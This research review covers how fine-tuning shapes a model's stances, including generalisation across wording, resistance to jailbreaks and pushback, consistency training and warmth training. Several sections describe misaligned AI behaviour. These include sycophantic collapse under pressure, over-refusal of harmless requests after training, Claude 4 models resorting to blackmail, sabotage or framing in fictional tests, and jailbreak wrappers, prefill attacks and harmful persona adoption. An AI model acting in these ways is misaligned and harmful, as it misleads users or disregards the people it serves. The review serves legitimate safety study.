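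| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples all commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Six other forms (range) | 68–90% | 38–85% | 8–13% |

The figures again give the share of harmful requests answered at least once in ten attempts. Training on commands alone carried over only partly to the other forms, and hardly at all to the worst one. The mixture cut the worst figure from 85 to 8 per cent with little effect on general ability, but it made the model less reliable on plain commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the mixture contained fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the data was still mostly commands that the assistant obeyed.

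The same problem may affect finished models. The safety examples for two of the three families were more evenly balanced between commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet those models still refused less reliably when the grammar changed. A developer therefore has to compare the variety of the stance examples with that of the rest of the training data.

### Sentence patterns, formats and languages

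Swapping words for synonyms is a weak test of rewording. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 factual statements, giving each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, its own sentence pattern. The largest model scored 94 per cent on the trained wording and 93 per cent with synonyms. It also scored 93 per cent when antonyms replaced the key words, although the original answer no longer fitted the sentence. Its score on the trained wording fell to 40 per cent when the pattern belonged to another type of fact. The model was relying heavily on sentence structure, which the synonym test alone would not have shown. A test of the health policy should therefore include prompts with a new structure, and some with the old structure but a true belief.

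The format of the answer can matter just as much. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) required answers in a template that looked like code, 22 per cent were misaligned. GPT-4.1 reached 31 per cent under the same instruction. A developer who tests only in plain chat could miss behaviour that appears when another program requests structured output.

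Surface features of the training examples can also spread too far. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that after three assistants learned 9,600 short factual answers, their median reply to unrelated prompts fell from 190 words to 20, and one model answered a request for a letter with a single sentence. Scores on written tests fell by 35 points on average, while scores on a multiple-choice test changed by no more than three. Much of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, so the models had probably kept more of their knowledge than the written tests suggested. Stance examples with uniformly brief replies could likewise make a model curt everywhere, and a judge might score that as a change of attitude.

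Translation seems to weaken refusals less than a change of tense does, at least in languages that safety training has covered well. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the internal signal for refusal in Japanese, Korean or Russian also controls refusal in many other languages, while the signal found in Yoruba transfers poorly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) similarly finds that the signals from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect, even in those languages. Both papers study finished assistants with extensive safety training. Their results make it plausible that a stance taught in English would carry over to German, but 200 English conversations are a much weaker basis for this than the training those assistants received.

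### When a single wording is enough

A developer can vary the wording of the requests in the training data, their subjects, the formats and system prompts, or the style of the answers. Each kind of variety takes effort, and varied wording isn't always necessary. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models fine-tuned to produce random values from a stated probability distribution, using training prompts that all followed one template. For all 12, the fine-tuned version did better on its worst rewording than the original did on its best. Rewording barely affected several of the larger models and affected the smallest ones most.

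Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found the opposite with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model on about 4,000 moves, with a prompt that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98 per cent of similar puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves as numbers or letters. It kept using the old names, and when the experimenters accepted those, it solved 93 per cent.

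Lin and colleagues then gave the moves four random names in each training example and stated in the prompt what each name meant. Success with new names rose from zero to between 84 and 92 per cent, while success with the original names fell from 98 to 91 per cent. The model had learned to read the instructions, but it had not learned to plan further ahead, and it did no better on larger puzzles or puzzles with more boxes.

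The two experiments differ in what stayed fixed during training. The probability prompts gave a different distribution in each example, so the models had to read it, and the later rewording changed only how it was presented. In Sokoban, the names of the moves never changed during training, so the model could ignore them, but the test required it to read them. In the 200 health conversations, the user's belief is always false, so the model can likewise ignore whether it is true. More rewordings of false beliefs would not teach the model to check whether a belief is false.

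In the safety experiment with Llama, commands led sometimes to help and sometimes to refusal, while questions always led to help. A question was therefore a reliable sign that the model should help, which may explain why changing the grammar did so much more damage there than in the probability experiment.

### More subjects or more examples of each

Several experiments hold the number of examples fixed and vary the number of different tasks those examples cover. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models from scratch, on a million examples each, to apply rules such as "replace *iss* with *art*" to strings of letters. The models failed on new rules when trained on fewer than 300 distinct rules, however many examples of each they had seen, but succeeded when trained on more than 1,000, even with few examples of each. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen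 Tasks* (2024), a forerunner of that work, reached the same conclusion, also with the number of examples fixed.

The rules also had to differ in kind. When they all involved one narrow pattern, such as repeated letters, models trained on 500 rules or fewer never generalised to less restricted rules. Mixing several patterns helped if there were enough rules.

In a more realistic experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, replacing some of the programming examples with general questions and answers. They measured performance as the average score on four programming tests.

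| Programming examples | General examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the programming examples helped slightly more than adding 55,000 new ones, but replacing a quarter barely helped. These differences are small, and the best proportion will depend on the task. The threshold of several hundred rules probably doesn't apply to stances either, because the small models had no pretraining. The 80 questions in PALMS were enough to change GPT-3's attitude on questions unlike those it had trained on. The benefit of variety does carry over to stances: once a subject has a reasonable number of examples, a new subject is likely to add more than another example of the old one.

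Fewer studies have looked at variety in the answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on one stock refusal sentence with training on 15 phrasings, some formal, some brief and some sympathetic, while keeping the explanation that followed the same. Models trained on the varied phrasings refused fewer harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Training on the explanation alone worked better still. This may be because a model can easily learn to produce a fixed sentence in response to alarming words, whereas an explanation has to fit the request. For the health policy, this favours training on many different ways of correcting someone, all of them polite.

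### Unused tools and varied system prompts

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested the effect of varying a conversation's setting without changing the user's request. They were investigating why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where the model works with little supervision and can call tools (functions that let it, for example, send an email or change a file). Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training was adequate for chat but did not fully cover situations where the model acts on its own.

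The experiment used reinforcement learning rather than SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. The experiment started from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, after some initial supervised training. The original training tasks covered many topics, but most put a harmful request in the user's message, with no system prompt or a short, simple one.

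Kutasov and colleagues made a second version of these tasks. They kept each user message word for word and added tool definitions that were never useful for the request. They also wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. Every conversation still included a human user, and the model never had to act on its own. They then trained models on mixtures with and without these altered tasks.

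Kutasov and colleagues tested the models on situations that tempt an AI system to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Models trained partly on the altered tasks improved faster on these tests. They call the improvement "small but significant" when reporting the result, but write in their introduction that the method "substantially reduced" such misconduct. They show the effect only as curves over training and give no number for its size, so the more modest description is safer.

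The gain is still notable, because the altered tasks did not teach the model how to behave when acting alone. One explanation is that the original training had led the model to associate good conduct with bare chat, and that adding unused tools and long system prompts weakened that association. However, the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the effect of each is unknown. Some of the new system prompts also contained arguments for the harmful request, which made the tasks harder as well as more varied. A run with long but neutral system prompts would separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty.

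Training on ordinary chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas also improved behaviour in the test, even though the chats didn't match its format. But other findings suggest that setting matters. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### Two ways to spend 200 conversations

Suppose the developer can use 200 health conversations and is choosing between two training sets. The narrow set has 200 wordings of one situation, in which a user believes that cold weather causes colds. The broad set has ten wordings for each of 20 false beliefs, including the one about colds. Training takes the same number of steps with either set. The entries below are predictions based on the experiments above, not measurements.

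| Test prompt | 200 wordings of one belief | 10 wordings each of 20 beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The colds belief in a new wording | Very reliable correction | Reliable correction, with more lapses on unusual wordings |
| A new health belief, such as sugar and hyperactivity | Uncertain, since the model may have learned only what to say about colds | Correction in most cases |
| The sugar belief, taken for granted in a question about party food | Weak | Good if the ten wordings include indirect ones |
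| A user who claims to be a paediatrician | Weak, except perhaps on colds | Weak unless some wordings include pressure |
| Napoleon's height | Little change | Some increase in correction |
| A summary of an article that contains an error | Little change | Little change |
| A true belief about health | Contradiction mainly of claims about colds | Contradiction of a wider range of claims |

The model trained on the broad set should do clearly better on new health beliefs and slightly worse on the belief about colds. It may also contradict correct users on a wider range of claims, because neither set includes a user who is right. Swapping two of the 20 false beliefs for true ones, such as that handwashing prevents infection, would reduce this risk and probably help more than the 20 corrections it displaces.

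The developer could hide the difference between the two plans by choosing test prompts at random. If they hold out 20 of the 200 broad conversations this way, about eight of the other nine wordings of each held-out belief will remain in the training set on average, so the test would measure only whether the stance survives rewording. To measure whether it extends to new beliefs, they have to hold out every wording of a belief together. Results from different wordings of the same belief are also related, so 200 test prompts built from 20 beliefs should not count as 200 independent results, and the developer should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole beliefs.

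The developer's choice of wordings is also partly chance. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) trains a separate model on each of 21 versions of one task prompt, the original and 20 paraphrases, and tests every model on the trained task and two others. This design can measure how much results vary with wording. With five or six such runs, the developer could roughly estimate whether a gap between the narrow and broad sets exceeds the variation from wording alone.

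A third plan would use 200 different beliefs with one conversation each. Judging by the string-replacement results, where new rules helped even when each had few examples, this might generalise at least as well as the broad set. The wording would also vary if a different person wrote each conversation. But if one language model wrote all 200 from the same instructions, the conversations could still share an opening phrase, a sentence pattern and a length.

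## Whether the stance survives pressure and hostile framing

Many users keep pushing until they get the answer they want. The forty health conversations in which the user repeats a false claim may not prepare a model for someone who argues for an hour, becomes upset, or hides the question inside a story. Each of these users adds something different to the question, and the model should respond to each differently.

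| Pressure | What the user does | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | Says that cold weather causes colds, then asks whether it does | Gives the same answer as if the user had offered no opinion |
| Repeated insistence | Rejects the correction turn after turn, without new evidence | Keeps the correction, perhaps explaining it another way |
| Emotional appeal | Says how much it hurts that nobody believes them | Acknowledges the distress and keeps the correction |
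| Role-play | Asks the model to play a doctor who agrees | Plays the part if it is harmless, without presenting the claim as true |
| Wrapper | Surrounds a request the model would refuse with misleading text | Refuses, as it would without the text |

"Jailbreak" is the usual name for the wrappers and for role-play used for the same purpose. Pressure can also be unintentional. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes case studies of models losing their usual character. Some involved a single hostile prompt or slow escalation, but in others the content of the conversation caused the change, although the user had not sought bad behaviour.

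### Pushback over many turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how long finished models hold a correct position. A second language model plays a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, picking from 24 tactics and responding to the tested model's latest message. A judge counts a collapse only when the tested model states the false claim as plain truth, so partial concessions do not count. The table gives the percentage of 100 false facts and 100 stereotypes on which each model had collapsed.

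| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The false-fact figures include between two and eight items per model that the model never answered correctly. Some positions that survived the early challenges collapsed later. GPT-5.6 Terra still held its position on 75 false-fact items after five turns, but collapsed on 20 of those in the next five. Of the 42 that remained after turn 20, it collapsed on seven by turn 25. A test in which the user objects only once would miss most of these failures.

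Lack of knowledge explains few of the collapses. In models that expose their reasoning, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed. Adding medical facts to the training data would therefore do little to prevent them. Longer reasoning did not prevent them either. A version of the small open model Olmo 3 trained to reason at length collapsed on 88 per cent of the false facts, compared with 90 per cent for a version without that training, and it did worse on stereotypes.

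Emotional appeals were most strongly associated with yielding. The model's position weakened in 44 per cent of the turns that used one. However, the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. Assigning the tactics at random would test whether the appeals caused the yielding. The simulated user also cross-examines the model almost without pause, as Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIGS*, and few real users do that for 25 turns.

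### Early synthetic data against sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user against the evidence. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) describes an early attempt to train it away, using examples generated from 17 public language data sets. Each example contained a claim, such as that a certain film review was positive, and a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with it. The model then had to say whether it agreed with the claim.

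Separate random draws decided whether the claim was true and whether the professor agreed with it, so the professor's opinion gave no information about the right answer. In the toy model of the "I heard that" phrase, this is like showing the phrase equally often with true and false beliefs, so that training does not consistently push the phrase's weight up or down. The professor was also right about half the time, so a model could not do well by always disagreeing.

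The test used 2,500 obviously wrong sums that a mathematics professor endorsed. Before training, models of every size tended to agree with the professor. After 1,000 training steps, the models with at least 62 billion weights rejected nearly all the sums, although the training data contained no arithmetic. On questions of opinion, such as politics, the models' agreement with the user fell by only 4.7 to 10.0 per cent.

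The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, instead agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it could not tell true claims from false ones, which would make the correct answers in the training data look random to it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by testing each model without the professor's opinion and removing the claims it got wrong. Without that filter, a 62-billion-weight model also behaved erratically. A developer who trains a model to correct people should therefore check that it can tell which of their beliefs are false.

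### Consistency training step by step

Consistency training replaces the labelled answers with the model's own. The developer records the model's answer to a clean prompt, such as "Does cold weather cause colds?" The developer then adds an irrelevant cue before the question, such as "I'm a nurse and I'm sure it does," and trains the model to answer as it did without the cue.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. The output version, bias-augmented consistency training, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an unusual source of answers. If θ₀ stands for the weights before training and *y*\* for the answer that the model gave to the clean prompt, the loss is

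$$L_{\text{output}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y^*_{<t}\right), \qquad y^* \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p_{\text{clean}})$$

The activation version works on the numbers that each layer passes to the next, called activations, and uses no answers at all. It compares the activations *h* at layer *l* and token *t* under the two prompts:

$$L_{\text{activation}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,t} \left\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(p_{\text{clean}}) \right\rVert^2$$

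*N* is the number of layer and token pairs. The clean activations stay fixed as the target. The average covers only the tokens both prompts share at the end, here the question about colds.

The activation version grew out of an experiment without training. Irpan and colleagues replaced a small Gemma model's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt as it read. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Training the same model to produce the clean activations itself raised the share to 64 per cent, a rise less than half as large.

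Their largest test used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column of the table shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by an older model. They ran each method separately against sycophancy and against jailbreaks, and the first two rows come from the sycophancy runs.

| Share of test prompts | Before | Output version | Activation version | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 81.4% |
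| Correct on general knowledge | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 66.4% |
| Answers a harmful request in a wrapper (ClearHarm test) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 11.2% |
| Answers a harmless request that looks harmful (WildJailbreak test) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 87.5% |

Gemini had little sycophancy left to remove. Gemma 3 27B had more, and both versions raised its resistance from about 68 to 80 per cent. Against jailbreaks, the output version worked far better than the activation version. Each model was trained on between 830 and 1,330 examples in which the original model had refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. The test mixed familiar kinds of wrapper with new ones, so the 2.9 per cent does not show how well the training worked on new kinds alone.

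The damage to general knowledge in the last column came from answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. The older answers in the jailbreak runs came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and did less damage. A developer who takes stance examples from another model should therefore avoid one much weaker than the model being trained.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already shows on clean prompts. If the health model corrects 40 per cent of false beliefs when a user asks neutrally, its recorded answers will leave the other 60 per cent uncorrected. The developer would have to teach the policy first and then discard the recorded answers that break it, much as Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly.

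### Four versions on five models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two internal versions in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. One matches the model's attention, or how much each token draws on each earlier token. The other matches activity in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The researchers trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion weights on 4,000 sycophancy prompts and measured how much more often a model chose an answer after the user hinted at it. On new prompts, 78 per cent of this effect remained after output training, 19 per cent after MLP training, 4 per cent after activation training and 2 per cent after attention training.

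Those gains came from questions with a right answer. On a separate set of mostly opinion questions, training reduced how often the models agreed with the user only from 90 per cent to between 78 and 84 per cent. The 2023 synthetic data had also worked better on facts than on opinions.

The output version did not make models more resistant to jailbreaks in this study. The average share of harmful ClearHarm requests that they answered went from 35 to 36 per cent, whereas in the earlier Gemini study it fell to 2.9 per cent. Gautam and colleagues had less data, with only 65 to 175 suitable requests per model, each in up to four wrappers. They also trained a small LoRA add-on, while the Gemini study updated the attention weights directly and searched for the best learning rate. Nobody has tested which difference mattered. Attention training lowered the average to 27 per cent, but it raised the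 figure for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, from 6 to 27 per cent.

The best method also depends on whether the pressure is in the prompt or in the answer. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and leaves the prompt unchanged. The model's activations while it reads the prompt are therefore unchanged too, so the internal versions have almost nothing to learn from. Output training cut the extra compliance caused by these attacks to zero in both models tested, from 52 per cent in a Llama model and 36 per cent in a Gemma model.

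Output training also helped most with repeated rejection, where a simulated user turns down every answer for 20 turns. Before training, 62 per cent of a Gemma model's final replies to everyday prompts showed strong distress. After output training on 1,868 examples, none did, while the three internal versions raised the share to between 85 and 90 per cent. The test scored distress, not whether the model kept a correct answer, so it does not show that the same training would prevent the collapses in *SPINE*. After output training, the model was also about 14 percentage points more likely to follow a misleading argument in the prompt.

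Placing biographical facts about a person before a question can lead a model to answer as that person. Given 32 facts about a harmful figure, a Gemma model took on that identity 93 per cent of the time. Gautam and colleagues trained it on only 200 examples with facts about Hitler and 200 ordinary ones. After the output version of this training, the model adopted none of 44 identities, 43 of which were not in the training examples. Training on facts about Gandhi instead worked just as well. The model seems to have learned to ignore biography in general, because it also stopped answering as Marie Curie, a role that a history teacher might want it to play.

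They also tried out whether training against one pressure helps with others:

- **From jailbreaks to other pressures.** Output training on jailbreaks cut the effect of a user's hint to 42 per cent of its original size. Distress under rejection fell from 4.5 to 0.8 on a ten-point scale.
- **From sycophancy to rejection.** MLP training against sycophancy raised distress from 4.5 to 5.9.
- **From rejection to sycophancy.** Output training against distress left 94 per cent of the effect of a hint.

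The jailbreak training did not reduce jailbreaks on this model, with the ClearHarm figure going from 49 to 51 per cent. Its benefits elsewhere may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, and the transfer experiment has no matched control to rule this out. Gautam and colleagues argue that training transfers when two pressures require the same response and backfires when they require opposite ones. Their main example of backfiring is a figure for harmful requests that rose from 49 to 87 per cent after training against distress. This is weak evidence because they label the figure as successful attacks in the main text and as refusals in an appendix.

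### Trained character against a system prompt

A developer can also set a stance without training, by describing it in a system prompt. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared prompting with training under attack. They described 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving and sycophantic, in about ten first-person statements each. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights to prefer a larger model's in-character answers to their own. They then trained each model on 12,000 transcripts it had written, in which it reflected on its character or talked to a copy of itself.

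In the main test, the models answered 500 ordinary questions, each followed by one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier then predicted the character from each reply. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models stayed in character most reliably on average. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations at every reply, worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

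In a second test, Maiya and colleagues put an answer from the original, untrained model into the conversation and asked the trained model for more. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the 12,000 transcripts and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models trained with them. They did not vary the number or variety of transcripts, so a few hundred might have done as well.

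The comparison with system prompts needs some caution because a system prompt and an order to drop the role are both instructions, and a model that follows instructions well may reasonably obey the later one. The test also measured manner over a single turn, so a sarcastic tone that survives one instruction is weak evidence that a correction would survive 25 turns of argument. A sarcastic assistant might also stay sarcastic when a user sincerely asks it to speak plainly.

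Training does not always beat a prompt, even when nobody attacks the model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares models trained on written rules about risk with models that have the same rules in the prompt. The best of the trained versions of Gemma-4-31B made the cautious choice more often than the version with the rules in its prompt. Training did not make Qwen3.5-9B much more cautious on medium-stakes bets, whichever set of rules was used.

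The trained character is also hard to tell apart from the model's earlier behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which mainly tests whether character survives later training that rewards misconduct, adds arbitrary rules about cheese and favouring America. The original model had no such preferences, so any sign of them must come from the training. The original model already partly followed the rules on honesty and harm, so the effect of training on those is harder to see. A test of politeness under pressure has the same problem, because most assistants are already polite.

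### When a model holds too firm

A model could pass most of these tests by never changing its answer. In all forty health conversations with an insistent user, the user is wrong, so the examples also fit a rule of repeating the first answer whenever someone objects. A model following that rule would repeat a mistake about a vaccine even after a nurse quoted the current guidance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered nearly all the harmless WildJailbreak requests before output training, but refused about a quarter of them afterwards. The set has only 105 prompts, all chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would fix the problem, but they did not try it. The past-tense repair of GPT-3.5 Turbo also caused needless refusals, and how many depended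 heavily on the number of ordinary conversations in the training mix.

A model's tendency to contradict users who are right is harder to study, because many tests cannot detect it. Wei and colleagues did not test whether their models would agree with correct sums, because the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even without a user's opinion. Pulipaka and colleagues note that one earlier benchmark counts any change of answer as sycophancy, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. Their own test has separate rules for resisting pressure and for changing position when new evidence justifies it.

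They also score firmness separately from coldness. In 500 everyday scenarios of five user messages each, eight widely used models tended to yield. When told to put accuracy first, the models became cold and dismissive. The health policy asks for politeness as well as correction, so a model that only recites the facts to an upset user also fails.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) proposes a way to test for stubbornness and sycophancy with one question. The prompt contains a user's unsupported claim and a passage of evidence that points to a different answer. Only the passage's answer counts as correct. A model that keeps its original answer is classed as stubborn, and one that adopts the user's is classed as sycophantic. The passages are deliberately counterfactual, so a model that trusts well-established knowledge over a false document also counts as stubborn, though trusting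 established knowledge might be safer in medicine.

### How many hostile examples a stance needs

The successful experiments used between 200 hostile examples, for the biographical facts, and a pool of up to 100,000, for the synthetic data of 2023. Gautam and colleagues worked with models that misbehaved mainly when a particular system prompt was present, and trained them on at most 200 of the models' own answers without that prompt. With the prompt restored, the share of misaligned answers fell from between 29 and 40 per cent to near zero, and most paraphrases of the prompt also lost their effect. In all these cases, the model already gave good answers without the pressure. A new stance may need more examples, because the model has to learn the stance as well as how to keep it under pressure.

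None of these experiments varied the number of hostile examples alone. Wei and colleagues came closest by changing the share of anti-sycophancy data in the training mix. A share of 16 per cent was enough to change how the larger models answered false sums, but their agreement with users' opinions kept falling as the share rose. Forty hostile conversations out of 200 would be 20 per cent, but those models drew on far more examples, so the comparison gives little reassurance.

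How a model is trained to answer hostile prompts matters at least as much as whether the training includes them. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that included hostile personas. A control model trained with the same personas but random rewards gained no measurable resistance. Supervised training on hostile prompts with inconsistent answers would probably be just as useless.

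The developer could make better use of the forty conversations by varying the user's behaviour. In some, the user could insist for several turns, and in others become upset. In perhaps ten, the assistant could start with a mistake and correct it when the user supplies good evidence. The developer would leave the mistaken reply out of the loss so that the model does not learn it. This division is a guess, since nobody has measured the best proportions for a small set.

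The effect of longer training conversations is just as uncertain. In a dialogue with ten rounds of pushback, the model maintains its correction ten times. Training on that dialogue might teach persistence better than training on ten dialogues with one round each, or it might only teach the model to repeat itself. An experiment could test this by training separate models on 10, 40 or 160 conversations, with one, three or ten rounds of pushback in each, and then testing every model over 25 turns with users who are sometimes right.

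## How training for tone changes accuracy and agreement

Training a model to be kind could make it worse at correcting mistakes, and the health policy asks for both. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at the University of Oxford tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They rewrote ordinary assistant answers in a warmer tone, trained five models on the rewritten answers and measured how often the models were wrong. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, has more detailed tables.

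### The training data and the warmth score

Ibrahim and colleagues took their data from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They sampled equally from six kinds, including factual questions, creative requests, technical help and refusals, for a total of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 message pairs. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as if the user's closest friend were speaking, and told it to validate the user's feelings and keep every fact unchanged.

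The models were Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, the researchers used GPT-2, a small older model, to compare how likely a reply *y* is after a warm opening and after a cold one:

$$W(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{“My friend said”}) - \log P(y \mid \text{“The stranger said”})$$

The full score uses several openings of each kind. Warmth rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so the tests used models trained for two epochs. Human raters also found the replies warmer.

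### More errors, and somewhat more agreement

The test questions covered trivia, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. Warm models made more errors on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on myths, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, while the abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which fits particular models and conditions better than the average.

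Some of these errors had nothing to do with pleasing the user. When asked which war without American participation had the most casualties, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

The researchers also added remarks about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. The gap in error rate between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user was sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The same analysis in the preprint gives a gap of 7.6 points without the belief, so just under a third of the 11 points is extra agreement, and the rest is errors that the warm models would have made without the user's stated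 belief.

The results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. This table from the preprint gives the increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points, with the average of the five models in the last row.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
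| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

When users expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between the warm-trained and original models widened for Qwen and both Llamas but narrowed for Mistral and GPT-4o. When users only stated a false belief, the gap widened for just three of the five models. The evidence that warmth training lowers accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models agree more, or that it lowers accuracy most for sad users.

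This is spillover to a new behaviour rather than to new subjects, because the training conversations already covered many subjects and GPT-4o was supposed to keep their content unchanged. The study measured accuracy, agreement with false beliefs, refusals and general ability. It also found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. It did not test whether warm models give in during a long argument, or whether their political opinions or descriptions of themselves change.

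### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its purpose, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks.

Warm models mostly kept their general ability, scoring about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The larger models therefore probably did not lose knowledge, but answers on these tests are just a letter or a number, so training may still have changed how the models answer in conversation.

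Refusals of harmful requests also stayed within two points of the original rate in every model, so the errors do not come from a general collapse of safety training. On the medical test, however, the original Llama 70B refused 633 of about 14,000 prompts, while the warm version refused only 50. Llama 8B changed similarly. The scoring left out refusals, so the warm Llamas were scored on hundreds of questions that the originals had refused. If those questions were harder, they could explain part of the Llamas' medical gap, but less than five points of it.

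Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79 per cent of conditions. Training on these conversations therefore cannot by itself explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

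The cold models are not a neutral baseline, however. Cold Llama 70B did better than the original model, perhaps because short, direct answers suit factual questions. Comparing warm with cold may therefore exaggerate the harm from warmth. Cold GPT-4o was also trained at a lower learning rate than warm GPT-4o because its training was less stable.

### Training on the original answers

A simpler control is to train on the same conversations without rewriting them. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, 2026) used this control with three models of about 8 billion weights. They drew 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites.

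Both versions lost about the same amount of accuracy. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 7 points on the myths test, 7 on trivia and 5 on medicine after training on the original answers, and by 6, 7 and 5 points after training on the warm answers. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than to warmth.

That conclusion fits their own experiment better than the Oxford one. They used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, which the Oxford results also suggest are easier to damage. The original answers came from early versions of ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o wrote the warm and cold rewrites in the Oxford study. As with the Gemini model trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, some of the harm may have come from imitating a weaker model. Training the same models on original, warm and cold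 answers would show how much each factor contributes, but neither team did this.

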